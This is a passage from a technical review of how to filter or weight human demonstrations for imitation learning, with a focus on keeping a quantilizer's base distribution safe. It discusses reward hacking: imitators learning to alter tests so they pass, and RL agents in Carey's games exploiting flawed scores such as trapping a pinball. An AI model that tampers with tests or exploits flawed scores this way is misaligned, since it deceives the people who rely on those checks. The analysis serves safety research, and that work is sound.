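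ILEED is therefore a softer form of exclusion. A person has almost no influence on π* in situations where their expertise is near zero, but can still count fully in situations they handle well.

The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. On robomimic's Square task, its average success over seven groups of operators was 66.4%, against 61.6% for cloning with memory. It did better with six of the groups, but the two methods tied at 78.0% on the seventh, which combined all six operators. The tie is a little disappointing because the full set has the widest range of skill, so sorting people should help most there.

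Beliaev and colleagues also tried to estimate players' skill from chess endgames. They divided players into five groups by rating, hid the ratings, and estimated expertise levels of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933, in the right order from weakest to strongest. The differences are small, and each estimate pooled the games of a fifth of the players, so this doesn't show that ILEED can rank individuals from a few dozen records.

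In all the experiments with human data, ILEED assigned each person a single expertise level for all situations, because letting it vary didn't help. Varying levels mattered only in a simulation with three demonstrators, each an expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70 in that simulation, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for plain cloning. When the demonstrators acted well half the time on their other two tasks, ILEED earned 0.86, slightly less than the best demonstrator's 0.90.

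### People who err consistently

ILEED treats bad work as random, but people often repeat the same mistake, and some do it on purpose. One such person in a group causes little trouble. If nine developers fix the fault and one always alters the test, the best fit gives that one a low expertise. This wrongly describes the developer as acting at random, but it still removes their influence.

A bad habit is worse when many demonstrators share it. Suppose there are only two actions, fixing the fault and altering the test, and that six of ten developers alter the test while four fix the fault. If π* is to alter the test, the six get an expertise near 1, and the model gives their actions a probability near 1. The other four look random, with a probability of 1/2 each, so the probability of all the data is about (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. If π* is to fix the fault, the six look random, and the probability is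 about (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. The first explanation fits better, so the method learns to alter tests and assigns low expertise to the four developers who fix the fault.

A skilled person's bad habit can also stay in the data if it appears only in rare situations. If the model gives each person a single expertise level, someone who performs well elsewhere gets a high one. The model then applies that level in the rare situations too, where it has few other people's demonstrations for comparison.

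*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random component with an unknown bad policy, which can be consistent to any degree. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that a share αᵢ of person i's steps comes from a good policy and the rest from the bad one. All demonstrators share these two policies and differ only in αᵢ.

The method starts by training a classifier to predict who produced each step. Suppose Ann and Ben contribute equally, and 90% of Ann's steps are good but only 10% of Ben's are. A good step then came from Ann with probability 0.9, and a bad step with probability 0.1. If f is the probability that a step is good, the probability that Ann produced it is 0.1 + 0.8f. So when the classifier gives Ann a probability of 0.7, the step is good with probability 0.75.

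In practice, each person's share of good steps is unknown too. LEOS-IL starts from random guesses, scores the steps, counts how many of each person's steps look good, updates the shares and repeats. But you can't tell from the data alone which kind of step is the good one. If Ben is the one with 90% good steps, the same classifier output of 0.7 means the step is good with probability 0.25. A person therefore checks a few steps, and the method swaps the labels if necessary. The experiments used five checks, and one worked about as well.

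This handles shared habits better than ILEED does, because a person rather than the majority decides which behaviour is good. It also does more than filter people, since it uses the demonstrator's identity as the signal but scores single steps. It then trains an agent by trial and error to earn high scores, while continuing to update the scoring model. A quantilizer that used this agent as its base distribution would no longer draw on human behaviour.

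In Ant, a simulated walking task, with six demonstrators whose share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL reached a reward of about 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for plain cloning. It also scored slightly higher than a standard method trained only on the good steps (5,660). When the shares ranged from only 5% to 15%, LEOS-IL still reached about 5,932, but its first estimates of skill were poor. For example, it estimated the weakest demonstrator's share at 15% instead of 5%.

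But Pan and colleagues simulated all of these demonstrators by mixing steps from a fully trained agent with steps from an early version of it, so the assumption of one good and one bad policy was true by construction. Real developers have different bad habits. The comparison with ILEED was also uneven, because LEOS-IL could train by interacting with the environment and ILEED could not.

### Capping the people does not cap the imitator

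A chess model trained only on weak players can play better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence*, using games from the site Lichess. They trained one model only on players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game, without being told the rules. The first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed 1500.

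The result depends on temperature (τ), which controls how random a model's choices are. The usual method raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1, the model imitates the frequencies in its data. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chess models did best at τ = 0.001, where they almost always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

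At temperature τ = 1, a perfect imitator can't beat the best person in its data if everyone faces the same situations and contributes equally. Its expected score on a decision is the average of the people's expected scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a low temperature, however, the imitator in effect picks the most common move. If every player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders in different ways, the right move is still the most common, so the imitator plays it every time.

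The gain came from a few important positions. According to a strong chess program, the lower temperature raised the 1000-rated model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-rated model failed to improve because the players it was trained on were less varied, and those players did choose more uniform moves in common positions. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player probably doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

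Voting removes only the mistakes that people don't share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on simulated experts who each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. But the researchers note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. If 60% of a company's developers change the test at a certain point, a model that imitates them at low temperature will do so almost every time.

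So excluding strong players doesn't reliably limit what an imitator can do, and excluding weak ones isn't always necessary for good play. For a quantilizer, though, lowering the temperature is a drastic step filter. An action that people take 40% of the time becomes 2.5 times as likely, and over ten such steps the density ratio is about 9,500. Even if a designer excludes few enough people to keep the ratio within a factor of 2, this setting could raise it far more. The imitator should run at a temperature of 1 to keep the base distribution human.

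### What is lost with the person

Excluding a demonstrator removes their way of working along with their mistakes. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which tested a portable system for steering pairs of robot arms, found that each participant brought the two arms together in a distinct area, even when the task and surroundings were the same. If only one person approaches a task from the left, excluding that person leaves no examples of that approach in the data.

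In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between differences in the paths operators take, which they regard as useful strategies, and differences in speed, which make learning harder. They corrected for speed and kept the paths, whereas excluding slow operators would have removed their paths as well. The correction improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pre-training data would have.

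The value of more people also depends on the range of tasks. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a large collection of first-person videos of skilled work, cites earlier research in which pooling several operators' data made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the problem. It adds that no controlled study of training on such videos has yet varied the number of people while holding the hours of video fixed.

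Ranking demonstrators by overall skill particularly disadvantages specialists. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote more often about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Filtering these experts by general knowledge would have removed some who were the only good source on something. Similarly, an overall ranking of developers could exclude one who is mediocre at most repairs but understands the payment system.

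Weak demonstrators also supply most of the examples of recovering from mistakes. Suppose strong developers wipe a folder by accident once in 1,000 repairs and weak developers do it once in 50. In 500 repairs from each group, the weak developers will provide about ten examples of restoring the folder, and the strong ones will probably provide one or none. An imitator trained only on the strong group can still wipe the folder, since no imitator is perfect, and it will have seen few if any examples of how to restore it. This may partly explain why the worse operators' data helped the imitators with memory in robomimic, although the experiment didn't test this.

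Useful behaviour can also look like poor work. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, robots had to choose the correct arm for a task, but the recorded view didn't always show what they needed. Demonstrations in which the operator first looked around raised the robots' accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. Looking around takes time, so the operator would score worse on a record based on speed.

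Excluding whole demonstrators also wastes good demonstrations. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben made 500 repairs each, and 90% of Ann's passed but only 30% of Ben's. Excluding Ben throws away 150 repairs that passed and keeps 50 of Ann's that failed, along with any in which she altered a test.

Whether excluding people lowers the hidden cost, k, depends on who causes it. If kᵢ is person i's expected hidden cost, then k for the retained data is the weighted average of kᵢ over the people who remain. Suppose 20 developers contribute equally and k is 0.001. If one of them does all the tampering, excluding that person brings k to zero and barely changes the rest of the data. If all 20 tamper equally rarely, excluding any ten of them leaves k at 0.001.

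## What happens when trajectories are kept or dropped by outcome?

A filter on outcomes ignores who made each repair, so it would keep Ben's 150 successes and drop Ann's 50 failures. If the filter keeps a share p of the records, the density ratio of the kept records is at most 1/p, but an imitator can exceed that limit through luck.

### How success changes the odds of an action

Suppose that when a test fails, 60% of the company's developers read the error log first and 40% guess at a fix. The test then passes for 90% of the log readers and 40% of the guessers. Out of 100 attempts, 54 log readers and 16 guessers succeed. The filter keeps those 70 attempts, and an imitator trained on them reads the log 54/70 = 77% of the time.

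Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write V(s,a) for the chance that an attempt succeeds once someone has taken action a in situation s, and V(s) for the average chance of success in that situation over everything people do there. Among successful attempts, the probability of action a is then:

π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) × V(s,a)/V(s)

So filtering multiplies each action's frequency by its chance of success divided by the average chance of success. Here the average is 70%, so reading the log becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times as common and guessing becomes 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times as common.

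Keeping only successful trajectories removes few of the mistakes that people usually recover from. If 70% of all trajectories succeed, and developers who accidentally wipe a folder still succeed 67% of the time, the imitator will wipe folders 0.67/0.7 = 96% as often as people do. An edit that makes every test pass becomes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as common, the largest possible increase, whether it fixes the fault or alters the test.

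### The best change of a given size

Developers also commonly use success conditioning to train language models, for example by fine-tuning a model on its own highly rated answers. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the method makes the best change to a policy within a size limit that the data determine.

Russo measures size by the chi-squared divergence. For a new policy π′ in situation s, this is:

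χ²(s) = Σ π(a|s) × (π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1)²

The term in brackets is the proportional change in how often the policy takes an action. The limit comes from a similar quantity, which Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the choice of action affects success:

I(s) = Σ π(a|s) × (V(s,a)/V(s) − 1)²

The totals for the whole task are the sums of χ²(s) and I(s) over all situations, each weighted by how often successful attempts visit it. By the theorem, π₊ has the largest first-order improvement in the chance of success among all policies whose total χ² is no larger than the total action-influence. The first-order improvement is calculated as if people carried on in their usual way after each changed action, and it ignores that a new policy also reaches different situations.

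In the proof, the improvement is a sum over actions, where each term is the change in an action's frequency times that action's relative advantage, V(s,a)/V(s) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of fixed size makes this sum largest when the relative changes in frequency are proportional to the relative advantages. Success conditioning meets this condition because it makes the two equal.

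The relative improvement, the size of the change and the action-influence are therefore equal in every situation. In the error log example, all three are 0.122. The chance of success rises from 70% to 78.6%, a relative increase of 12.2%.

Russo also proves that exact success conditioning can't lower the chance of success. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect imitator, and "success" means whatever the filter checked.

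The chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much more often a new policy can take rare actions, which helps if the rare action is an exploit. Suppose people take an action once in 1,000 times in some situation, and the policy's divergence from their behavior there is limited to 0.1. The policy can then take the action at most 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared measure, compared with about 3.7% under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more common in reinforcement learning.

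But a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest density ratio, and chi-squared is an average. If an action with a probability of one in 10,000 becomes ten times as likely, it adds only about 0.008 to chi-squared. Russo points out that a developer can calculate the chi-squared change from the old and new models without any new attempts. However, a small value doesn't rule out a large increase in the probability of a rare action.

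### Small differences lead to small changes

Russo gives an example in which success conditioning helps little. People choose between two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. They pick each option half the time, so they succeed 50% of the time. The options make up 49.5% and 50.5% of the successes, so an imitator trained only on the successes picks them at those rates and succeeds with probability 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always picking the better option would give 0.505, so success conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

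A developer could repeat the process by letting the imitator make new attempts, keeping the successes and training again. Each round multiplies the odds of the better option by 0.505/0.495, so it would take about 230 rounds before the imitator picked it 99% of the time. But after the first round, the new data come from an AI system instead of people. Russo shows that the procedure turns into REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, if the developer collects fresh attempts after every small training update.

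A single round of filtering by outcome changes behavior only slightly, which is an advantage for a base distribution. The imitator still acts as people did where the choice of action barely affects success.

### The imitator can't copy luck

The 1/p bound fails in the following two-round game. A player succeeds by winning at least one round. In each round, the player chooses action A, which wins with probability 0.9, or action B, which wins with probability 0.1. People choose A and B equally often, so they win half of their rounds and succeed 75% of the time. If the filter keeps only successes, 1/p is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33.

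A player who chooses A in round one succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because a player who loses still has a 50% chance in round two. The imitator therefore chooses A 0.95/0.75 = 1.267 times as often as people do. After a loss, success depends only on round two, where A succeeds 90% of the time against an average of 50%, so the imitator chooses it 1.8 times as often. The imitator is therefore 1.267 × 1.8 = 2.28 times as likely as people to follow the path A, loss, A, well above 1.33.

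| | People | Kept records | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A in round one | 50% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Lose round one | 50% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Follow the path A, loss, A | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Succeed | 75% | 100% | 92.9% |

The kept records stay within the bound, since the path is only 1.2 times as common in them as in the raw data, but they make A look safer than it is. Among the kept players who chose A in round one, only 5.3% lost that round, because the filter removed everyone who lost it and then lost again. The imitator copies the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck", so it loses with A 10% of the time, as any player does.

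The cost bound fails in the same way. Suppose the path (A, loss, A) causes a hidden harm of 1 and every other path causes none. People then have an expected hidden cost of 0.025, and the bound for the filtered data is 0.025/0.75 = 0.033. The imitator's expected cost is 0.057, which is above the bound.

If there is no luck and every attempt starts from the same situation, the imitator stays within the bound. Each action then always leads to the same next situation, so V(s,a) equals V in that situation. The ratios along a successful path are V(s₁)/V(s₀), V(s₂)/V(s₁) and so on, ending in success, where V is 1. Their product is 1/V(s₀), which is 1/p, because all the other terms cancel.

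The ratios no longer cancel when luck also changes the chance of success. On the path A, loss, A, the first action raises that chance from 0.75 to 0.95, the loss cuts it to 0.5, and the second action raises it to 0.9. The product of the imitator's ratios includes both rises but not the fall.

In a long task, this can happen many times. For example, a game might last up to ten rounds. In each round the player chooses A, which wins the whole game half the time, or B, which loses it half the time. Otherwise play continues, and a coin toss decides the game if it is still undecided after the tenth round. People choose A and B equally often and win half the time, so 1/p is 2. The imitator chooses A 75% of the time, so a path with ten As in a row becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely. Such a path is still rare, rising from one attempt in 524,288 to about one in 9,100, so this is worrying only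 if the path could do enormous harm.

Getting an easy assignment is also luck, and probably a more common kind in software. Suppose half of the repairs are easy and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and pass 30%. Overall, 60% pass, so 1/p is 1.67, and a quarter of the kept repairs are hard. If the company still gives the imitator hard repairs half the time, a successful way of doing a hard repair can become 1/0.3 = 3.33 times as likely as it was among the staff. To get a valid limit, the company would have to calculate p separately for each kind of repair.

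Luck also makes it harder to predict how well an imperfect imitator will do. Let M be the largest ratio between how often a situation appears in the kept records and how often a perfect imitator would encounter it. Let Δ be the real imitator's extra prediction error on the kept records. Russo proves that the real imitator's success rate differs from the perfect imitator's by at most √(MΔ/2). In the two-round game, M is about 1.10, so an error of 0.02 could lower the success rate by up to about 10 percentage points. When a language model writes text, M is 1 because adding a word has no random outcome.

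### Imitating a lucky score

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied imitators that learn from attempts with a particular score. They describe a choice between three actions that are equally common in the data. The first always scores 1. The second is a gamble that scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never scores exactly 1.

If a developer keeps only the attempts that earned 1, a third of them are gambles that succeeded by luck. The imitator gambles at the same rate, so its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, even though the data included the safe action. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the filter still removes every losing gamble.

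This is consistent with Russo's theorem, since the chance of earning 1 rises from 50% to 83%. But the developer cared about average earnings, which the filter did not check.

Paster and colleagues prove that such an imitator can reliably reach a goal only under a demanding condition. If you already know which actions someone took, you must learn nothing more about how the environment responded from finding out that they reached the goal. Winning money at roulette fails this condition, because you can infer from the win that the wheel stopped in the right place.

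Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts so that knowing an attempt's group gives no information about the environment's random responses. It then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. A winning gamble would be grouped with losing ones and score −2.5. The researchers tested ESPER on data generated by automated policies, using tasks with a maximum expected return of 1. It reached 0.99 in the game Connect Four and 0.81 in the puzzle 2048, while conditioning on raw returns reached 0.80 and 0.57.

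A company could use the same idea by judging a repair method on its average pass rate instead of on whether it worked once. This needs many comparable repairs, though, and somebody has to decide which ones count as the same method.

### Setting the bar too high

Many tasks have a numerical score, so the developer has to decide what counts as success. Russo describes a method that uses the score directly, by scaling it to run from 0 to 1 and keeping each trajectory with a probability equal to its scaled score. The average chance of being kept then equals the average scaled score, and the guarantee of improvement still holds. Developers more often set a threshold and keep everything above it, which amounts to using a proxy for the score.

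For each situation, Russo compares the improvement in the true score under the two methods:

improvement with the proxy / improvement with the true score = √(I_proxy/I_true) × correlation

The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates actions than the true score does, and the correlation measures how well the two agree about which actions are better than average. A proxy can therefore beat the true score if it separates actions much more sharply and still mostly agrees with it. If the correlation is negative, the filter makes performance worse.

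Russo illustrates this with 100 options that people choose equally often. One option has an average score of 0.9, and its results are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 and tend to score either very high or very low.

With the method that stays true to the score, the imitator chooses the good option 1.8% of the time instead of 1%. If the developer keeps only scores above 0.8, the good option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile option about 30%, so the imitator chooses the good option about 3% of the time. The average score then improves roughly 2.6 times as much as with the first method.

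At a threshold of 0.99, the good option passes only 1.5% of the time, while a typical volatile option passes about 6% of the time. After this filtering, the imitator chooses the good option only about 0.2% of the time, and its average score is lower than before.

A stricter filter is not always better. If the software company kept only repairs finished within a time limit, a moderate limit might favour skilled developers, while a very short one might favour people who guess and are occasionally right on the first try.

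### Carey's three games

Carey tested his trajectory-filtering quantilizer on three games, each with a deliberately flawed score. He set q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 and trained each version five times.

| Game | Human trajectories | Flawed score | True aim | Result compared with imitating everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | Somewhat worse |
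| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Stay upright and travel forward | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey also trained agents by reinforcement learning to maximize each flawed score. They got high scores by doing the wrong thing. The car stayed on a hill away from the finish line, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely. The filtered imitators did better than these agents on the true aim in all three games, but so did plain imitation, so this is weak evidence that the filter helped.

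The Hopper result makes sense because, in the human records, people whose robots leaned forward also tended to get them further. In Mountain Car, stricter filtering raised the flawed score but did not improve true performance. This is what Russo's formula predicts for a poorly aligned proxy.

The Video Pinball result is harder to explain. It was the only game that met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, since the hidden part of the score could only be a penalty. The guarantee limits how much harm the quantilizer can do, but it doesn't ensure that the quantilizer will beat imitation. The number of points showed no clear trend as q got smaller, so the imitators may have failed to learn what the best players did differently. At q = 0.01, they had only about four games to learn from, compared with about 38 in Hopper.

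Filtering's one clear success, in Hopper, came from an imitator that didn't sample from human behaviour as a quantilizer should. The human players' keys applied full force to a joint in one direction, full force in the other, or none, but the imitator applied the average of the forces it predicted. If it predicted that a player was equally likely to push either way, it applied no force. It could also apply in-between forces that no player had used, so the bound on the density ratio no longer held.

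### Scoring attempts that all succeeded

Robotics researchers often start with demonstrations that all completed the task, so they can't use the outcome to choose which to keep. Instead, they have tried scoring demonstrations by how predictable or smooth they are, and by how they affect the robot that learns from them.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, favour predictable demonstrations. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between situations and actions:

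mutual information = H(actions) − H(actions, given the situation)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The result is high if the actions vary a lot overall but are easy to predict from the situation. The first term prevents a robot that always does the same thing from scoring high. DemInf estimates how much each step contributes to the total, averages these contributions over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages.

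On robomimic's can-moving task, training on DemInf's selection raised the success rate by over 10% compared with training on all the data. On a real robot that had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the selection, even though half of the demonstrations were deliberately poor. DemInf's selection still did far better than a random half, so the demonstrations it kept were better, but not by enough to make up for the lost data.

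Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf can score pauses too highly. If a robot stands still for a long time, its next action is very easy to predict, which raises the score without helping with the task. They recommend removing pauses first and checking that every demonstration succeeds. They also chose not to filter single steps by score, because the exact moment when a gripper should close is hard to predict but essential. A step filter might remove that moment while keeping easy movements through empty space.

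Smoothness has a similar weakness, since *Learning from the Best* acknowledges that a demonstration can be smooth and still not be a good way to do the task. In a block-pushing task in that paper, a robot trained on the 100 smoothest of 200 demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% for all 200 and 59% for random sets of 100. On robomimic's Square task, the success rate with the 50 smoothest demonstrations was 75% or 72%, depending on the measure of smoothness, compared with 76% for all 300.

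### Scoring demonstrations by what the robot learns

Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, judges demonstrations by whether the robot can copy them successfully. It works as follows:

1. Train a robot on all the demonstrations and record its attempts at several stages of training.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from the robot's position at each moment, whether the attempt will succeed.
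3. Apply the classifier to the human demonstrations and average its predictions over each one.
4. Drop the demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own attempts, then train again.

This reduces the effect of luck because the classifier is trained on the robot's failures as well as its successes, so a grip that often fails for the robot gets a low score. In a task where the robot had to pick up a marker pen, most of the demonstrations the method removed showed people holding the pen by the edge of its cap.

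Across four real-world tasks, Demo-SCORE raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points. In simulation, it needed as few as ten robot attempts from each stage of training. But the classifier could easily learn quirks of one stage. When the researchers stopped checking it against attempts from a different stage, average success on a peg task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

On the same peg task, dropping whole demonstrations gave 94.4% success and dropping only low-scoring chunks of demonstrations gave 93.4%, compared with 79.9% without filtering. The difference between the two methods is too small to favour either. The data mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with many generated by scripted programs, so these results aren't good evidence about purely human demonstrations.

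Demo-SCORE can make the training data much less representative of what people did. On the peg task, it removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. At 67%, each remaining trajectory's share of the data roughly triples. The paper notes that the method may reduce the range of situations the robot can handle, and recommends it only for the final stage of training.

*CUPID* estimates how much each demonstration affects the robot's success. It first estimates how strongly each recorded step encouraged each action the robot took. It then adds up these influences to score the demonstration, counting them as positive if the robot's attempt succeeded and negative if it failed.

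In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the human demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the weight in the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original robot always slid the bin and failed every time, so Demo-SCORE couldn't be used, because it needs some successes to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained robot succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf didn't solve the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and it rated them as low quality for that reason.

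CUPID also showed that the demonstrations people rate highly aren't always the most useful. On robomimic tasks, DemInf's selections had the highest human quality ratings, but robots trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square.

None of these experiments measured hidden harm, so they can't show whether the selected demonstrations would make a safer base distribution for a quantilizer.

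A small set of trusted examples can replace the success label. *Quality over Quantity* used ten successful demonstrations to score a mixture of 100 successes and 100 failures in a simulated task. Of the steps it kept, 99.4% came from successful trajectories. A developer could try the same thing with ten repairs that an expert had checked for altered tests. It might not work as well, because dishonest repairs are probably much harder to tell from honest ones than failed attempts to move a can are from successful ones.

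Dropping a whole trajectory can also be wasteful when only one part of the record is wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for demonstrations in which the written instruction didn't match what the robot did. Removing those flagged by its main method raised average success on a set of real tasks from 73.8% to 78.8%, but removing those flagged by a competing method lowered it to 67.5%. Keeping the flagged demonstrations and correcting their instructions raised success to 90.0% with the main method and 85.0% with the competing one.

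## What happens when single steps are rejected after review?

Correcting the instruction on a mislabelled demonstration saved the rest of the record. Step masking similarly saves the rest when a reviewer rejects some of the actions. The rejected steps stay in the imitator's input, but it is trained to imitate only the others.

### How masking works

Write hₜ for the history before step t, meaning the task, the earlier actions and their results, and write aₜ for the action taken at that step. The imitator gives the action a probability π_θ(aₜ|hₜ), where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Each step also gets a mask, mₜ, which is 1 if the reviewer accepted the step and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes the masked loss:

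L(θ) = − Σ mₜ log π_θ(aₜ|hₜ)

A rejected step gets a mask of 0, so it adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the history of every later step. If every mask is 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that masking rejected steps takes little extra engineering, because developers of language-model agents already mask the environment's responses. They do this because the model should learn to issue commands and doesn't need to predict their output.

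Suppose a developer accidentally wipes a folder, notices, restores it and then fixes the fault, and a reviewer rejects only the wiping step. The loss still includes the restoring step, and the history before it still shows the folder disappearing. The imitator therefore learns what to do after wiping a folder without being trained to wipe one.

Deleting the mistaken step would also remove it from the history, so the imitator might learn to restore folders that nobody had wiped. Deleting the restoration as well would keep the record consistent but leave no example of recovery.

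Masking a rejected action doesn't penalize it. The action becomes less likely only if training raises the probability of other actions in similar situations, since the probabilities must sum to one. If the imitator started as a language model that already tended to take the rejected action, and the records contain few accepted alternatives, it may keep taking that action.

*OpenCUA* (2025), which presents 22,625 human demonstrations of computer use, argues for leaving mistakes in the demonstrations. Earlier projects asked for demonstrations in which every step was correct. According to the paper, this limited a model's ability to notice errors and recover from them.

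A developer can also rewrite a bad step. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots on the responses of a stronger AI model, some of which relied on memory that the planner would not have. Masking those responses raised the planner's success rate from 18.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting them instead, and keeping the versions a judge accepted, raised it to 64.6%. Rewriting left more steps to train on, but it still beat masking by about five percentage points after a similar number of training updates. For a quantilizer's base distribution, though, a rewritten step fails even the weakest sense of faithfulness, because no person took that action.

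### Masking steps in successes and in failures

The two most direct comparisons of trajectory and step filtering partly conflict. Both used data made by AI agents, so they provide evidence about performance but little about human behaviour.

In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model attempt 1,326 website tasks 16 times each. A second model judged which attempts had succeeded, and a third, o4-mini, scored every step of the successful ones from 0 to 10. The researchers masked the steps that scored 5 or below, which were more than half. An imitator trained on all 97,000 steps in a set of successful trajectories completed 29.9% of test tasks on average. One trained on only the 46,000 accepted steps completed 39.6% and did better on all ten test websites.

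In a larger comparison with repeated attempts, step filtering raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 32.6% to 43.4%, with margins of error below four points. On two other sets of web tasks, a model of the same size gained 2.4 and 4.7 points, both within the margin of error.

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts at software repair by an AI agent. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it whether the attempt had succeeded. They masked only the harmful steps and tested the imitators on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults.

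| Training data | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Successes and failures, nothing masked | 28.5% |
| Successes only, nothing masked | 30.9% |
| Successes, plus failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Masking made the failed attempts useful, which is plausible because most steps in a failed repair are sound. But masking the successes as well lowered the score by 2.8 points, whereas masking successes had raised it by almost ten points on the web tasks.

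Some of these differences could be due to chance. Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ by about 1.1 points. That is nearly as large as the 1.3-point advantage over outcome filtering, but the 2.8-point loss is less likely to be chance.

The difference between software and websites can't be the whole explanation either. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, also trained imitators on an AI agent's software repairs, most of them successful. Masking steps that produced an error message raised the repair rate by 2.0 points for a small model and 2.2 for a larger one.

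A more likely explanation is the quality of the review. When people checked 100 of o4-mini's scores on the web tasks, they rated 48 of the steps as poor, and o4-mini had caught 37 of these (77%). In a check of 444 steps from the software repairs, Claude had caught only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it had labelled harmful were not harmful.

Wrong rejections matter more in successful trajectories, where fewer steps are harmful. Claude labelled 7.1% of the steps in failed repairs as harmful, and 4.1% in successful ones. If the 444 checked steps were typical of the failed repairs, about 15% of the steps in those repairs were harmful, and Claude wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. If its error rates were the same in successful repairs, a rough estimate is that only about one in five of the steps masked there was harmful.

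The wrongly rejected steps probably had something in common, such as exploring the code, so masking them could weaken a particular skill, whereas losing 3% of the good steps at random would hardly matter. Tao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using plain error messages as their signal and exempting errors from reproducing a fault or running tests, since such errors are a normal part of repair work.

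The web experiment also compared whole trajectories chosen by outcome with single steps chosen by review, so the review itself, rather than the smaller unit, might account for some of the gain. *ClawTrack* (2026) selected only whole trajectories. From about 20,000 made by AI models, it chose 5,000 either at random from those with correct outcomes or by the highest scores for how the agent had worked. Choosing by score gave better results for all three sizes of model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) also selected whole trajectories made by AI agents, and got an overall score of 30.66 when it chose them by behaviour and 26.13 when it chose them by outcome. However, choosing by outcome led to improvements in eight of its twelve settings, compared with seven for behaviour. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit of reviewing steps while still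 keeping or dropping whole trajectories.

### What reviewers count as a good step

The grading instructions for the web tasks required o4-mini to suggest other actions and predict their results. If any of them was strictly better than the recorded action, the recorded action could score at most 6, just above the cut-off. A second-best action could therefore be kept, but it was still judged against the best action o4-mini could suggest. For example, scrolling lost points if the answer was already on the screen.

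In the software experiment, Claude had to imagine an ideal solution and compare each step with the shortest path to it. A step that moved away from this path, such as an edit to an irrelevant file, counted as harmful. A redundant step counted as unnecessary, and the imitator still trained on it.

Both standards favour steps that look optimal to the reviewer. Neither accounts for whether a competent person might reasonably have taken the same step with the information available at the time. This matters more for a base distribution, because the hope that hidden harms are small depends on how people normally behave. An AI reviewer shifts the data towards what the AI approves of, even if all the demonstrators are human.

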